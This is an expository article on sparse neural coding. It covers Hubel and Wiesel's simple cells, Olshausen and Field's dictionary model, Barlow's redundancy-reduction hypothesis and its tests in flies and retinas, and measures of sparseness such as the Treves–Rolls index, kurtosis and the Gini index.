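# Sparse coding and the case that sparse neural codes are efficient and interpretable

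## What a neural code is, and the argument for sparse ones

Sparse coding represents information by activating only a few units out of a large population for each input, with different inputs activating different sets. Vision scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s to explain how a brain might represent visual scenes. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it and now use it to look for readable structure inside large language models. Its advocates have argued that sparse codes are efficient and that their individual units are interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can state what each unit responds to.

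Neurons signal to one another mainly by firing brief electrical impulses. When an animal looks at something, some neurons in its visual system fire fast and others stay silent or nearly silent. A neural code is the rule that connects the thing seen with the pattern of firing. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, add the condition that the same thing must produce the same or a similar pattern each time it appears. Artificial neural networks also have codes in this sense. Their units are numbers that the network computes between its input and output, and a pattern is a list of these numbers.

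### Eight objects, three codes

Suppose a population of units has to distinguish eight objects: a ball, a cube and a cone, each in red, green or blue, except that there is no blue cone. For simplicity, each unit is either active (1) or inactive (0). Here are three codes that do this. In the sparse code, the six units stand for ball, cube, cone, red, green and blue, in that order.

| Object | Dense code (3 units) | Sparse code (6 units) | Local code (8 units) |
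|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 000 | 100 100 | 10000000 |
| green ball | 001 | 100 010 | 01000000 |
| blue ball | 010 | 100 001 | 00100000 |
| red cube | 011 | 010 100 | 00010000 |
| green cube | 100 | 010 010 | 00001000 |
| blue cube | 101 | 010 001 | 00000100 |
| red cone | 110 | 001 100 | 00000010 |
| green cone | 111 | 001 010 | 00000001 |

Three binary units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, so the dense code has exactly one for each object. On average, half of its units are active. Each unit is active for four of the eight objects, so knowing that one unit is active does little to identify the object. For example, if the first unit is active, the object could be a green cube, a blue cube, a red cone or a green cone. In 15 of the 28 pairs of objects, the two objects share at least one active unit, and in three of those pairs they share two. The sharing has no apparent pattern, and even the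 green ball and the blue cube share a unit, although they differ in both shape and colour.

The local code uses eight units for the same job and activates exactly one for each object, so no two objects share an active unit. A computer keyboard works like this, with one key for each character, while the ASCII code used to store those characters is dense. Both comparisons come from Földiák (2002), *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*.

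The sparse code uses six units, two of which are active for any object. Half of the 28 pairs of objects share one active unit, and the other half share none. In this code, a shared unit means that the two objects have a feature in common. The red ball and the red cube, for example, share only the unit for red.

A code with a third of its units active is not very sparse, and in so small an example the sparse and dense codes overlap about equally often. The difference grows with the population. With 1,000 units and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns, and two random ones share 0.1 active units on average. Two random patterns with 500 active units share about 250. Olshausen's lecture slides, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, compare the codes with a rule of thumb that N units can represent N items with a local code, roughly N to the power K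 with a sparse code that has K units active, and 2 to the power N with a dense code.

A dense code uses fewer units, but it can be harder for other units to read. Suppose a unit further along should switch on only for red objects. The simplest such unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. With the sparse code, it needs a weight only on the red unit. With the local code, it needs three weights, one for each red object. With the dense code above, no choice of weights works. Red ball and red cube have the patterns 000 and 011, and green ball and blue ball have 001 and 010. Each pair uses the second and third units once, so the totals for the two red objects have the same sum as the totals for the other two, whatever the weights. The red objects therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the green and blue balls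 are both below it. A different assignment of patterns would solve the problem for red, but Földiák's general point is that a single weighted sum can answer a much larger share of all possible questions when the code is sparse.

If a blue cone then appears, the sparse code can already represent it by activating the cone unit and the blue unit together, and whatever the reader has learned about cones or about blue things still applies. The local code needs a ninth unit, to which no earlier learning applies. The dense code has no unused patterns, so it needs a fourth unit.

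Finally, suppose a red cube and a green ball appear together, so that every unit belonging to either object is active. The local code represents both objects unambiguously. In the dense code, 011 and 001 combine to 011, which is the pattern for the red cube alone, so the ball is lost. The sparse code activates the units for cube, ball, red and green, but a green cube and a red ball would activate the same units. Földiák calls such unwanted readings "ghost" items, and they become more common as the fraction of active units rises.

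### Simple cells and their receptive fields

Most of the early argument about sparse codes concerned the primary visual cortex (V1, or the striate cortex in older papers), which receives signals from the eyes through a relay deeper in the brain. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light on the retina. For about a month they got very little response. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes how one neuron suddenly began firing rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector. The neuron was responding to a faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations.

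The receptive field of a visual neuron is the area of the retina where light changes the neuron's firing, together with the pattern of light that drives it. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) mapped such fields point by point. Their account is based on 45 neurons, each studied for two to nine hours. Light in some parts of a field raised the firing rate (excitatory regions), and light in other parts lowered it (inhibitory regions). One neuron had a narrow, upright excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on either side. A spot of light one degree wide at the centre excited it weakly, and a spot eight degrees wide that covered the whole field had no effect, because excitation and inhibition cancelled out. A vertical slit of light along the strip excited it strongly. The same slit laid horizontally had no effect, because it covered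 a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory regions.

Hubel and Wiesel later used the name "simple cells" for neurons whose fields divide in this way along parallel straight lines. Each simple cell responds to an edge or bar at one place, orientation and scale, and responds little to much finer or coarser patterns. In technical terms, its field is localized, oriented and bandpass.

### An image as a weighted sum

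In the toy example somebody had chosen the units in advance. For natural images there is no such list, and the theory of sparse coding needs a way to say what the units could be. The usual answer, which Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, wrote down for V1, treats a small patch of an image as a sum of fixed patterns, each in its own amount:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

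Here I(x,y) is the brightness of the patch at the point (x,y). The patterns φᵢ are the dictionary elements, which older papers call basis functions, and the numbers aᵢ are the coefficients. The dictionary stays the same for all images, and the coefficients change from one image to the next.

For example, a dictionary for patches of four pixels in a row might contain A = (1, 1, 1, 1), an even grey; B = (1, 1, −1, −1), an edge in the middle; and two finer edges, C = (1, −1, 0, 0) and D = (0, 0, 1, −1). The patch (7, 7, 3, 3), bright on the left and dark on the right, equals 5A + 2B, so describing it takes two nonzero numbers with the dictionary instead of four with pixels.

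Four elements are enough to build any four-pixel patch, but we can add a fifth, E = (0, 1, 1, 0), a bright bar. The dictionary is now overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the input has dimensions, so the same patch can be written in more than one way. For example, the patch (5, 9, 9, 5) equals both 7A − 2C + 2D and 5A + 4E. A sparse code uses the second sum because it has fewer elements. Overcompleteness is relevant to the brain because V1 has far more neurons than its input has fibres. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) gives more than 100 million neurons in V1 and about one million fibres in the optic nerve.

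In the V1 model based on this equation, each simple cell corresponds to one dictionary element, and the cell's activity corresponds to that element's coefficient. The match is inexact in two ways. First, an element is the pattern that a unit adds to the reconstruction, whereas a receptive field is the pattern that drives the unit. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field mapped their model units' receptive fields with spots of light, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done in cats, and found them very similar in form to the elements but not identical. Second, coefficients can be negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero impulses. Beyeler and colleagues describe a later variant that does not allow negative coefficients.

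### The argument in six claims

The case for sparse codes developed over several decades, and no single paper contains all of it.

1. Natural input is redundant, and a good code exploits this. Of all possible images people see only a tiny fraction, and within those one part of the picture helps to predict another. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, trace the thought to the psychologist Fred Attneave in 1954 and to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that early sensory neurons strip redundancy out of their input.

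2. Natural input comes from few causes at a time, so the code that matches it is sparse. A picture may contain millions of pixels and still show only a handful of objects in particular positions. Foldiak and Endres suggest that this is why a search for sparse components tends to find the causes behind an image.

3. Sparse codes are cheap and easy to learn from. Impulses cost energy, and a code with few active neurons needs fewer of them. Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, also list greater storage capacity in associative memories and easier reading by later stages of processing.

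4. The cortex uses sparse codes. Experimenters have long found it hard to hit on a stimulus that drives a given cortical neuron, and Földiák infers from the narrow preferences of V1 neurons that natural scenes strongly activate only a small fraction of them at any moment. A second line of support is that Olshausen and Field's model, which learned to describe photographs of nature with few active coefficients, arrived at elements that look like simple cells.

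5. The units of a sparse code stand for things a person can name. The root of this is Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, a paper of 1972 which held that the sensory system aims at the most complete representation possible with the fewest active neurons. The claim goes beyond sparseness. One could give each of the eight toy objects an arbitrary pair of the six units, and the code would be just as sparse, but no unit would then mean "red" or "cube". Földiák draws this contrast between random and meaningful sparse codes and attributes the meaningful kind to the cortex, following Barlow.

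6. The same holds inside artificial networks. The weighted sum carries over, with the network's internal activity in place of the image patch and "features" of the input, such as being written in French, in place of edges. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate it with an image-recognition network, in which the activity for a picture of an elephant plus the activity for a picture of a pink ball comes close to the activity for a picture of both. They argue that sparse coding can recover the separate concepts from such sums, and researchers have applied the method widely to language models.

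"Efficient" has several meanings in this argument. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, distinguish three kinds of efficiency. Representational efficiency is how well the neurons' responses avoid duplicating information, metabolic efficiency concerns the energy needed for impulses and wiring, and learning efficiency is how much a system can learn about the world from a few samples. A code might do well on one of these and badly on another. Beyeler and colleagues warn against reading "efficient coding", a term from information theory, as a statement about saving energy.

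"Interpretable" also has several meanings. Klindt and colleagues call a variable behind the data interpretable if a human could predict how changing it would change the input, for example that switching on the elephant variable would put an elephant in the picture. Other researchers write a description of a unit and test whether it predicts when the unit is active on new inputs. Others alter the unit and observe how the network's output changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that these last two tests support claims of different strength, because a network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

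## Redundancy and the efficient-coding hypothesis

The case for sparse codes starts from the claim that natural input is redundant and that a good code exploits this. "Redundant" here has the technical meaning it has in the theory of communication, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in the 1940s, when engineers wanted to know how much a telephone line or radio link could carry. The efficient-coding hypothesis is that sensory neurons have adapted to natural input and represent it efficiently by exploiting its redundancy.

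### Entropy, capacity and redundancy

Shannon treated a source of signals as a set of possible messages, each with its own probability. A message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information, so rare messages carry more than common ones. A message that arrives half the time carries one bit, and one that arrives once in 1,024 times carries ten. What the message means plays no part in this measure. The entropy H of the source is the average over all its messages:

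$$H = -\sum_m P(m)\,\log_2 P(m)$$

Entropy is also the smallest average number of binary digits per message that any code can achieve. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) illustrates this with an imaginary creature whose four DNA bases occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The obvious code uses two digits for every base. A code that writes the bases as 0, 10, 110 and 111 uses 1.75 digits on average, which is exactly the entropy.

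The capacity C of a channel, such as a wire or a bundle of nerve fibres, is the largest amount of information that it can carry per message. For n binary units it is n bits, and they carry that much only when all 2ⁿ patterns are equally common. Shannon's redundancy is the fraction of the capacity that the source leaves unused:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{C}$$

Atick splits this fraction into two parts. If Hᵢ is the entropy of unit i taken by itself, then

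$$R = \frac{1}{C}\Big(C - \sum_i H_i\Big) + \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i H_i - H\Big)$$

The first part is above zero when single units use their signals unequally often, and the second when the units depend on one another. In written English, dependence contributes more redundancy. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.76 bits per letter, but the unequal frequencies of the letters reduce this to 4.03. Shannon also accounted for how letters depend on their neighbours and estimated the true figure at about 1.4. English is therefore about 70% redundant, with roughly 15 percentage points due to unequal frequencies and 55 to dependence.

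### Two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) equally often. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to match, and here they match in 90% of images.

| First pixel, second pixel | Probability | Recoded: first pixel, "differ" unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0.45 | 0 0 |
| 1 1 | 0.45 | 1 0 |
| 1 0 | 0.05 | 1 1 |
| 0 1 | 0.05 | 0 1 |

The entropy is 2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 1.47 bits, against a capacity of 2 bits, so the redundancy is about 27%. Each pixel alone carries a full bit, so all of this redundancy comes from the dependence between the pixels.

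The last column keeps the first pixel and replaces the second with a unit that is active only when the two differ. This loses no information. For example, if the first pixel is white and the "differ" unit is active, the second pixel must be black. The four patterns keep their probabilities, so the entropy is still 1.47 bits. But the two units are now independent, because the "differ" unit is active in 10% of images whether the first pixel is black or white. Its entropy is 0.47 bits and the first pixel's is 1 bit, which add up to the full 1.47. On average 0.6 units are active, compared with 1 for the original pixels.

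The redundancy by Shannon's formula is still 27%, because there are still two binary units, but it has moved from the second part of Atick's sum to the first. Lowering it would require a smaller channel, for example one that packs 100 such images into about 147 binary units. In a code that compact, every unit has to be active about half the time. One can therefore use the same redundancy to make a code with fewer units, which is dense, or one with fewer active units, which is sparser. Much of the later confusion about efficient coding comes from treating these two uses of redundancy as the same.

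### What Attneave and Barlow proposed

Shannon had studied English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, did the same with a picture. It showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, and was divided into 50 rows of 80 cells. Subjects who had not seen it went through the cells in order and guessed the colour of each until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six subjects made 13 to 26. Attneave estimated that the picture held 34 to 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it 97.5% to 99.5% redundant.

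The subjects made their errors where the colour changed, and above all at corners, where a contour turns. Elsewhere they could extrapolate. In a separate experiment, Attneave had 80 people choose ten points to represent each of 16 outline shapes, and they mostly picked the places where the outline bent most sharply. Feldman and Singh, in *Information along contours and object boundaries*, later derived this result from Shannon's definition of information and added that, on closed outlines, a concave bend carries more information than an equally sharp convex one. The ink bottle is a very simple picture with three flat colours, but Atick cites studies of television signals from the same decade that put the redundancy of natural images above 90%.

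Attneave concluded that a major job of perception is to "strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation". He listed ten ways of doing so, such as giving the colour of a uniform area once, along with its boundary. Some of these methods also discard information. He thought one could transmit a sofa's upholstery, for example, by sending the statistics of its texture and letting the receiver fill in cells at random. For his sample texture, this would lose 19,600 bits without any viewer noticing.

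In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) distinguished discarding information from reducing redundancy. He considered three possible functions for a sensory relay, a place where one set of neurons passes signals to another. It might detect a few "passwords", such as the small moving objects that make a frog snap, or it might be a filter that the rest of the brain adjusts. Either function would discard most of the input. Under his third possibility, the redundancy-reducing hypothesis, the relay recodes its input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Barlow compared this to a newspaper that does not report last night's sunset. Readers still assume the sun set because they know that papers leave out such expected events. Similarly, a relay can use fewer impulses for expected input, and the original message remains recoverable.

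The economy that Barlow had in mind was in impulses. He assumed that the capacity of a nerve pathway depends on how often its fibres fire as well as on how many there are. If each of n fibres fires with probability p in a short time interval, the capacity per interval is

$$C = n\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

which is largest at p = 1/2 and falls as the fibres go quieter. By this definition the pixel code does reduce redundancy. Average activity drops from 0.5 to 0.3 per unit, capacity from 2 bits to 1.76, and redundancy from 27% to 17%.

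Barlow's rule for choosing a code was to give the most common input pattern the silent output and the rarest the output with the most impulses. Two binary inputs have 24 reversible codes, and the rule narrows these to two once the most common and rarest patterns are known. Barlow and P. E. K. Donaldson had already described a simple code finder of this kind in *Sensory mechanisms, the reduction of redundancy, and intelligence* (1959). In Barlow's worked example, much like the pixels above, one output fibre signals that the two inputs differ. He therefore predicted that sensory neurons may respond to rather complex features that no single input fibre carries. He also predicted that neurons should respond less to usual stimuli, and that the code should change when the statistics of the input change.

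Barlow also noticed that, by the same formula, a pathway with more fibres can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. The cortex has vastly more neurons than incoming fibres, so he speculated that at the highest level a very few active units, or even one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given moment. His argument for this extremely sparse code relied only on redundancy.

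### Tests in the fly's eye

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested the idea on the large monopolar cells of the blowfly, which receive signals from the light receptors of its compound eye. Such a cell can distinguish only a limited number of response levels. If it is too sensitive, many inputs drive it to its maximum and it cannot tell them apart. If it is not sensitive enough, it hardly uses its upper levels. It conveys most when it uses all levels equally often, and for that its response g to a contrast c has to follow the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts:

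$$g(c) = g_{\max}\int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc'$$

The response to a contrast should be proportional to the share of natural contrasts below it. The response curve is then steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare.

Laughlin measured how often each contrast occurs along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then recorded how the cells responded to sudden brightening or dimming from a steady background. Their responses lay close to the predicted curve.

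Laughlin's result covers only part of the hypothesis. He tested one cell, so he could examine the unequal use of signals but not dependence between units. The code he found is also not sparse, because a cell that uses all its levels equally often is strongly active as often as it is weakly active. This dense code is efficient when response levels are limited, whereas Barlow's impulse-saving code is efficient when impulses are limited. Some evidence also supports Barlow's prediction that codes shift with the input. In *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye*, Zheng, Nikolaev and colleagues recorded from the same class of cell in fruit flies, using contrast sequences from natural scenes, and concluded that adaptation in the network improves how the cells represent those sequences.

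Many neurons near the front of the visual system have a centre–surround receptive field, in which light at the centre excites the cell and light around it inhibits the cell. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) proposed that the surround uses the dependence between neighbouring receptors to predict the signal at the centre, and that the cell passes on only the difference. Suppose eight receptors in a row report 50, 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90, 90, and each output is a receptor's value minus the mean of its two neighbours. The six outputs that have two neighbours are 0, 0, −20, 20, 0 and 0. Only the outputs at the edge are non-zero, and edges are also where Attneave's subjects made their errors.

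Noise complicates this because, if the noise in each receptor is independent, subtracting the mean of two neighbours raises the noise variance by half, while averaging the three signals cuts it to a third. In dim light, few photons arrive and their number varies at random, so the difference between neighbours may be mostly noise and averaging works better. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore predicted that the inhibitory surround would become weaker and more diffuse as the light falls, and they found this change in the fly.

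### Tests in the retina

Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, worked out a similar theory for the mammalian retina. They described images by spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field, so that coarse patterns have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. In natural scenes the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², which is another way of putting the fact that nearby points tend to be alike. For the outputs of the retina to be uncorrelated, their power must be the same at every frequency, a condition known as whitening. The retina would then have to amplify each frequency by

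$$K(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/f^2}} = f$$

To test whether the visual system whitens its input, Atick multiplied published measurements of visual sensitivity in bright light by the 1/f amplitude of natural scenes. The product was flat, as whitening requires, from low frequencies up to the frequency at which sensitivity peaks. Beyond that, measured sensitivity falls, although whitening would require it to keep rising.

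Atick and Redlich again attributed this to noise. Its power is about the same at all frequencies, so a retina that kept amplifying fine detail would amplify mostly noise. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), they argued that the retina whitens its input only as far as the need to suppress noise allows. In Atick's version, one filter removes noise and a second whitens what is left. As the light dims, noise overwhelms lower and lower frequencies, and the combined filter shifts from favouring middle frequencies to passing only coarse patterns. The retina's output cells change in this way in cats and monkeys.

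The model also predicts that contrast sensitivity does not depend on the light level for coarse patterns and grows with the square root of the light level for fine ones. Experiments on human vision had already shown both effects. Atick compared the predicted curves with human measurements from 1967 and found good agreement. He calls the result "a parameter-free prediction" in the sense that only the light level changes from curve to curve, but he had to fix five constants beforehand. He also concedes that no experiment settles which principle governs the noise filter.

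This is good evidence that the retina exploits a limited kind of redundancy in natural scenes. A linear filter of this sort removes only correlations between pairs of points, and many different sets of receptive fields would remove them equally well. Atick and Redlich got centre–surround fields partly by assuming that all cells have the same small field, shifted across the retina. Nothing in their theory would single out the oriented, edge-like receptive fields of V1 simple cells.

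### Factorial and minimum-entropy codes

Removing all dependence, and not only the pairwise kind, would produce a factorial code. The units of such a code are statistically independent, so the probability of any pattern is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \prod_i P(y_i)$$

In the recoded pixels, for example, the probability of a white first pixel together with a difference is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, as in the table.

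Barlow et al. (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for reversible codes that minimise the sum of the entropies of the separate units. This sum can never be smaller than the entropy of the whole pattern, and the two are equal only when the units are independent. Despite the title, minimising the sum does not reduce the entropy of the whole pattern, which is the same under any reversible code.

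They showed how to find the best code when the probabilities of the inputs form a geometric progression, as those of the characters in ordinary text nearly do. For example, suppose four inputs have probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and are numbered in binary from most to least common as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The left unit is then active with probability 1/5 and the right one with probability 1/3, and multiplying the probabilities of the two units' states gives the probability of each input exactly. For other inputs, they approximated a minimum-entropy code by repeatedly recoding small groups of units.

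They also showed that adding units can lower the sum of the unit entropies. If three rare events each occur 1% of the time and nothing happens the other 97%, two binary units give a sum of at least 0.283 bits. Three units, one for each event, give 0.242 bits, and the entropy of the whole code is only slightly lower. The units of the larger code are closer to independent, and the code is also sparser.

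In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) explained why codes with independent units are useful. Redundancy gives an animal a model of "what usually happens", so it can notice the unexpected, and independent units make it easier to learn associations with combinations of events. If 1,000 binary units are independent, 1,000 probabilities are enough to calculate how often any combination should occur by chance. Otherwise, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns to keep track of.

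A factorial code need not be sparse. A thousand independent binary units that are each active half the time form a factorial code that is as dense as a binary code can be. The codes in the examples above were sparse because they had more units than the information required and because the structure of their inputs consisted of rare events.

### Barlow's reversal

Forty years after his original proposal, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, judged that he and Attneave had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong about compression. His main evidence was that the two human optic nerves together have just over two million fibres, while V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons. Information cannot increase between the eye and the cortex, but capacity apparently does, so redundancy must increase. If a V1 neuron could carry as much information as an optic nerve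 fibre, at least 99.8% of V1's capacity would be redundant. Beyeler and colleagues give a lower count of V1 neurons, but even that is about fifty times the number of optic nerve fibres.

Under the 1961 formula, V1 neurons could avoid exceeding the combined capacity of the optic nerves only by firing very rarely. If an optic nerve fibre fires in one out of ten intervals of a hundredth of a second, V1, with 500 times as many neurons, would match the capacity of the nerves only if each neuron fired in about one interval out of 16,000, or once in almost three minutes. By 2001, recordings from unanaesthetised animals had raised estimates of cortical firing rates, and Barlow saw no convincing evidence for a large reserve of neurons that hardly ever fire.

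He also had doubts about compression earlier in the pathway. Most mammals have far more light receptors than optic nerve fibres, but the receptors are much slower than the fibres, and in moderate or bright light only a small proportion of them are within their working range. The loss of capacity may therefore be smaller than one would expect from the numbers of receptors and fibres.

Barlow's other objection was that Shannon's engineer wants to send messages, while an animal needs to act on them. The engineer knows the messages' statistics, which are fixed, and can wait for a whole block of messages before encoding it. An animal has to learn the statistics as it goes and cannot wait that long. Compressed codes are dense, which makes it hard to count how often a particular thing occurs, and Barlow thought most learning depends on such counts.

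On this view, the brain needs a code that makes hidden redundancy explicit. In the original pixels, the rule that neighbours usually match is hidden, because each pixel is active half the time and the rule appears only in their joint statistics. In the recoded version, the rule can be seen from the "differ" unit alone, because that unit is rarely active. Barlow now described his old principle of saving impulses as a way to make redundancy explicit instead of a way to reduce it, and he called saving neurons "a bad idea".

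### What is left of the first claim

Natural input is clearly redundant. Besides the television studies, Barlow cites an experiment by Daniel Kersten in which people filled in missing pixels in natural images. It put the redundancy at 50% to 75%. Barlow suspected that the true figure is higher, since engineers can compress such images tenfold or more. The claim that neurons exploit this redundancy has solid support in the early stages of the visual system, where the work on flies and on the retina predicted measured curves from scene statistics and noise levels.

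The claim holds for the cortex only in its revised form, and that form has a drawback. Shannon's redundancy can be computed for any code, but it does not measure how explicit the code is. Barlow pointed out that negative correlations between units would make the patterns for different inputs overlap less, which helps an animal tell the inputs apart, but would also increase redundancy. He wondered whether reducing overlap might be the better goal. He also expected a fully factorial code to be exceedingly difficult to achieve with as many units as a sensory system has, except perhaps in stages. Attneave, too, came to think that the information theory of the 1950s "was simply too narrow" for psychology.

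Redundancy alone does not favour sparse codes over dense ones. Laughlin's cells exploit the statistics of natural scenes with a dense code, as would any system that had to send images through as few neurons as possible. The argument for sparseness also requires that neurons be plentiful but their activity use a lot of energy, and that the structure of natural scenes consist largely of features that each appear only rarely.

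## What "sparse" means and how it is measured

In the toy codes of eight objects, every unit was either active or inactive, so sparseness could be measured by counting the active units. Real neurons fire at many rates, and units in artificial networks can usually take any value. Researchers therefore need a rule that turns a list of activities into one number, and they have proposed dozens. They also have to decide which activities to put in the list.

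### Few units or few inputs

Suppose we record a population's responses to several inputs in a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Population sparseness is a property of a row and describes how few units respond to a given input. Lifetime sparseness, which some authors call selectivity, is a property of a column and describes how few inputs a given unit responds to.

Here are three codes in which four units respond to four inputs. Each entry lists the impulses fired by units 1 to 4.

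| Input | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 0 0 0 | 8 0 0 0 | 8 8 8 8 |
| 2 | 0 8 0 0 | 8 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 8 0 | 8 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 8 | 8 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

In each code, 4 of the 16 responses are active, so the average activity ratio is 25%. For on/off units, this average is the same over rows as over columns. But only code A is sparse in both senses. In code B, only one of the four units responds to each input, so population sparseness is as high as it can be. However, unit 1 responds to every input, so its lifetime sparseness is zero and the code carries no information about which input is present. In code C, every unit is highly selective, but they all respond to the same input. Foldiak and Endres use a case like this, with perfectly correlated units, to show that selective units are not enough to make a sparse code.

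Neural populations recorded in the cortex may resemble code B. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, use "pseudosparseness" for populations in which mostly the same neurons respond to every stimulus.

### The Treves–Rolls measure

Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced a measure for firing rates that works on either a row or a column. If the n rates are r₁ to rₙ, their activity fraction A is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. It is 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/n when only one is above zero. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled it to run from 0 for a dense code to 1 for the sparsest possible one:

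$$A = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n}, \qquad S = \frac{1-A}{1-1/n}$$

The rates (8, 0, 0, 0), (4, 4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) all have a mean of 2, so the squared mean is 4 in each case. For (8, 0, 0, 0), the mean of the squares is 64/4 = 16, so A = 4/16 = 0.25 and S = 0.75/0.75 = 1. For (4, 4, 0, 0), the mean of the squares is 8, so A = 0.5 and S = 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. For (2, 2, 2, 2), the mean of the squares is 4, so A = 1 and S = 0. In code B, every row is (8, 0, 0, 0) and scores 1, while the column for unit 1 is (8, 8, 8, 8) and scores 0. S is undefined for the other three columns because the formula divides zero by zero.

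For on/off units, A is the fraction of units that are active. For graded units, S depends on how unequal the rates are, not how high they are, so (80, 0, 0, 0) also scores 1, although it uses ten times as many impulses as (8, 0, 0, 0). A steady background rate lowers S. If every unit in (8, 0, 0, 0) fires two extra impulses, S drops from 1 to 0.57. The formula also requires nonnegative rates. The activities (2, −2, 2, −2) average to zero, which makes S equal to 1.33, even though all four units are equally active.

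### Kurtosis, thresholds and counts

Model units often have negative values, and for them theorists have mostly used kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution of responses:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\right]^2} - 3$$

Here r̄ is the mean response. Subtracting 3 makes K zero for a normal distribution (the bell curve). K is positive when the distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with many responses close to the mean and a few far from it. For example, if a unit's response is 0 most of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 equally often, K = 1/p − 3, where p is the fraction of inputs that drive it. K is therefore 7 for a unit active 10% of the time and 97 for one active 1% of the time.

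Activity sparseness is simpler. It is the share of units whose activity stays below a chosen threshold. Machine-learning researchers mostly use L0, the number of nonzero activities, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. Both go down as a code gets sparser. The next table shows all five measures for four sets of rates that each add up to eight impulses, with a threshold of 1.5 for activity sparseness.

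| Rates | S | Kurtosis | Activity sparseness | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.67 | 75% | 1 | 8 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.67 | −2 | 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.57 | −0.67 | 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 4 | 8 |

Kurtosis is negative even for the sparsest row, because four units are too few to have a heavy tail. With one active unit in a hundred, it would be 95. Lehky and colleagues found this dependence on population size in recordings too. Kurtosis also stays the same when every rate is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor, so it does not distinguish (5, 1, 1, 1) from (8, 0, 0, 0). Nor does it depend on the direction of the tail, so the rates (8, 8, 8, 0), with three active units and one silent one, also give −0.67. Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis is a sensible measure for firing rates, which cannot be negative.

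Activity sparseness does not measure how far the active units are above the threshold, and it depends on where the threshold is set. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the third row's sparseness from 75% to 0%. L0 counts a tiny activity the same as a huge one. L1 is 8 for every row because it depends only on the total activity, not on how that total is divided among the units.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six requirements, most of them from research on wealth inequality. In a list of activities, taking from a large activity to give to a small one should lower sparseness, as should adding the same amount to every activity. Multiplying every activity by a constant, or joining the list to a copy of itself, should change nothing. Adding zeros to the list or making one activity very large should raise sparseness. Only the Gini index,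 which economists use to measure income inequality, meets all six requirements. Hoyer's measure fails only the copying requirement. The paper does not test the Vinje–Gallant formula, but algebra shows that S ranks lists of a fixed length exactly as Hoyer's measure does. L0 and L1 both fail the first requirement, because moving one unit of activity to turn (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4) leaves L0 at 3 and L1 at 9.

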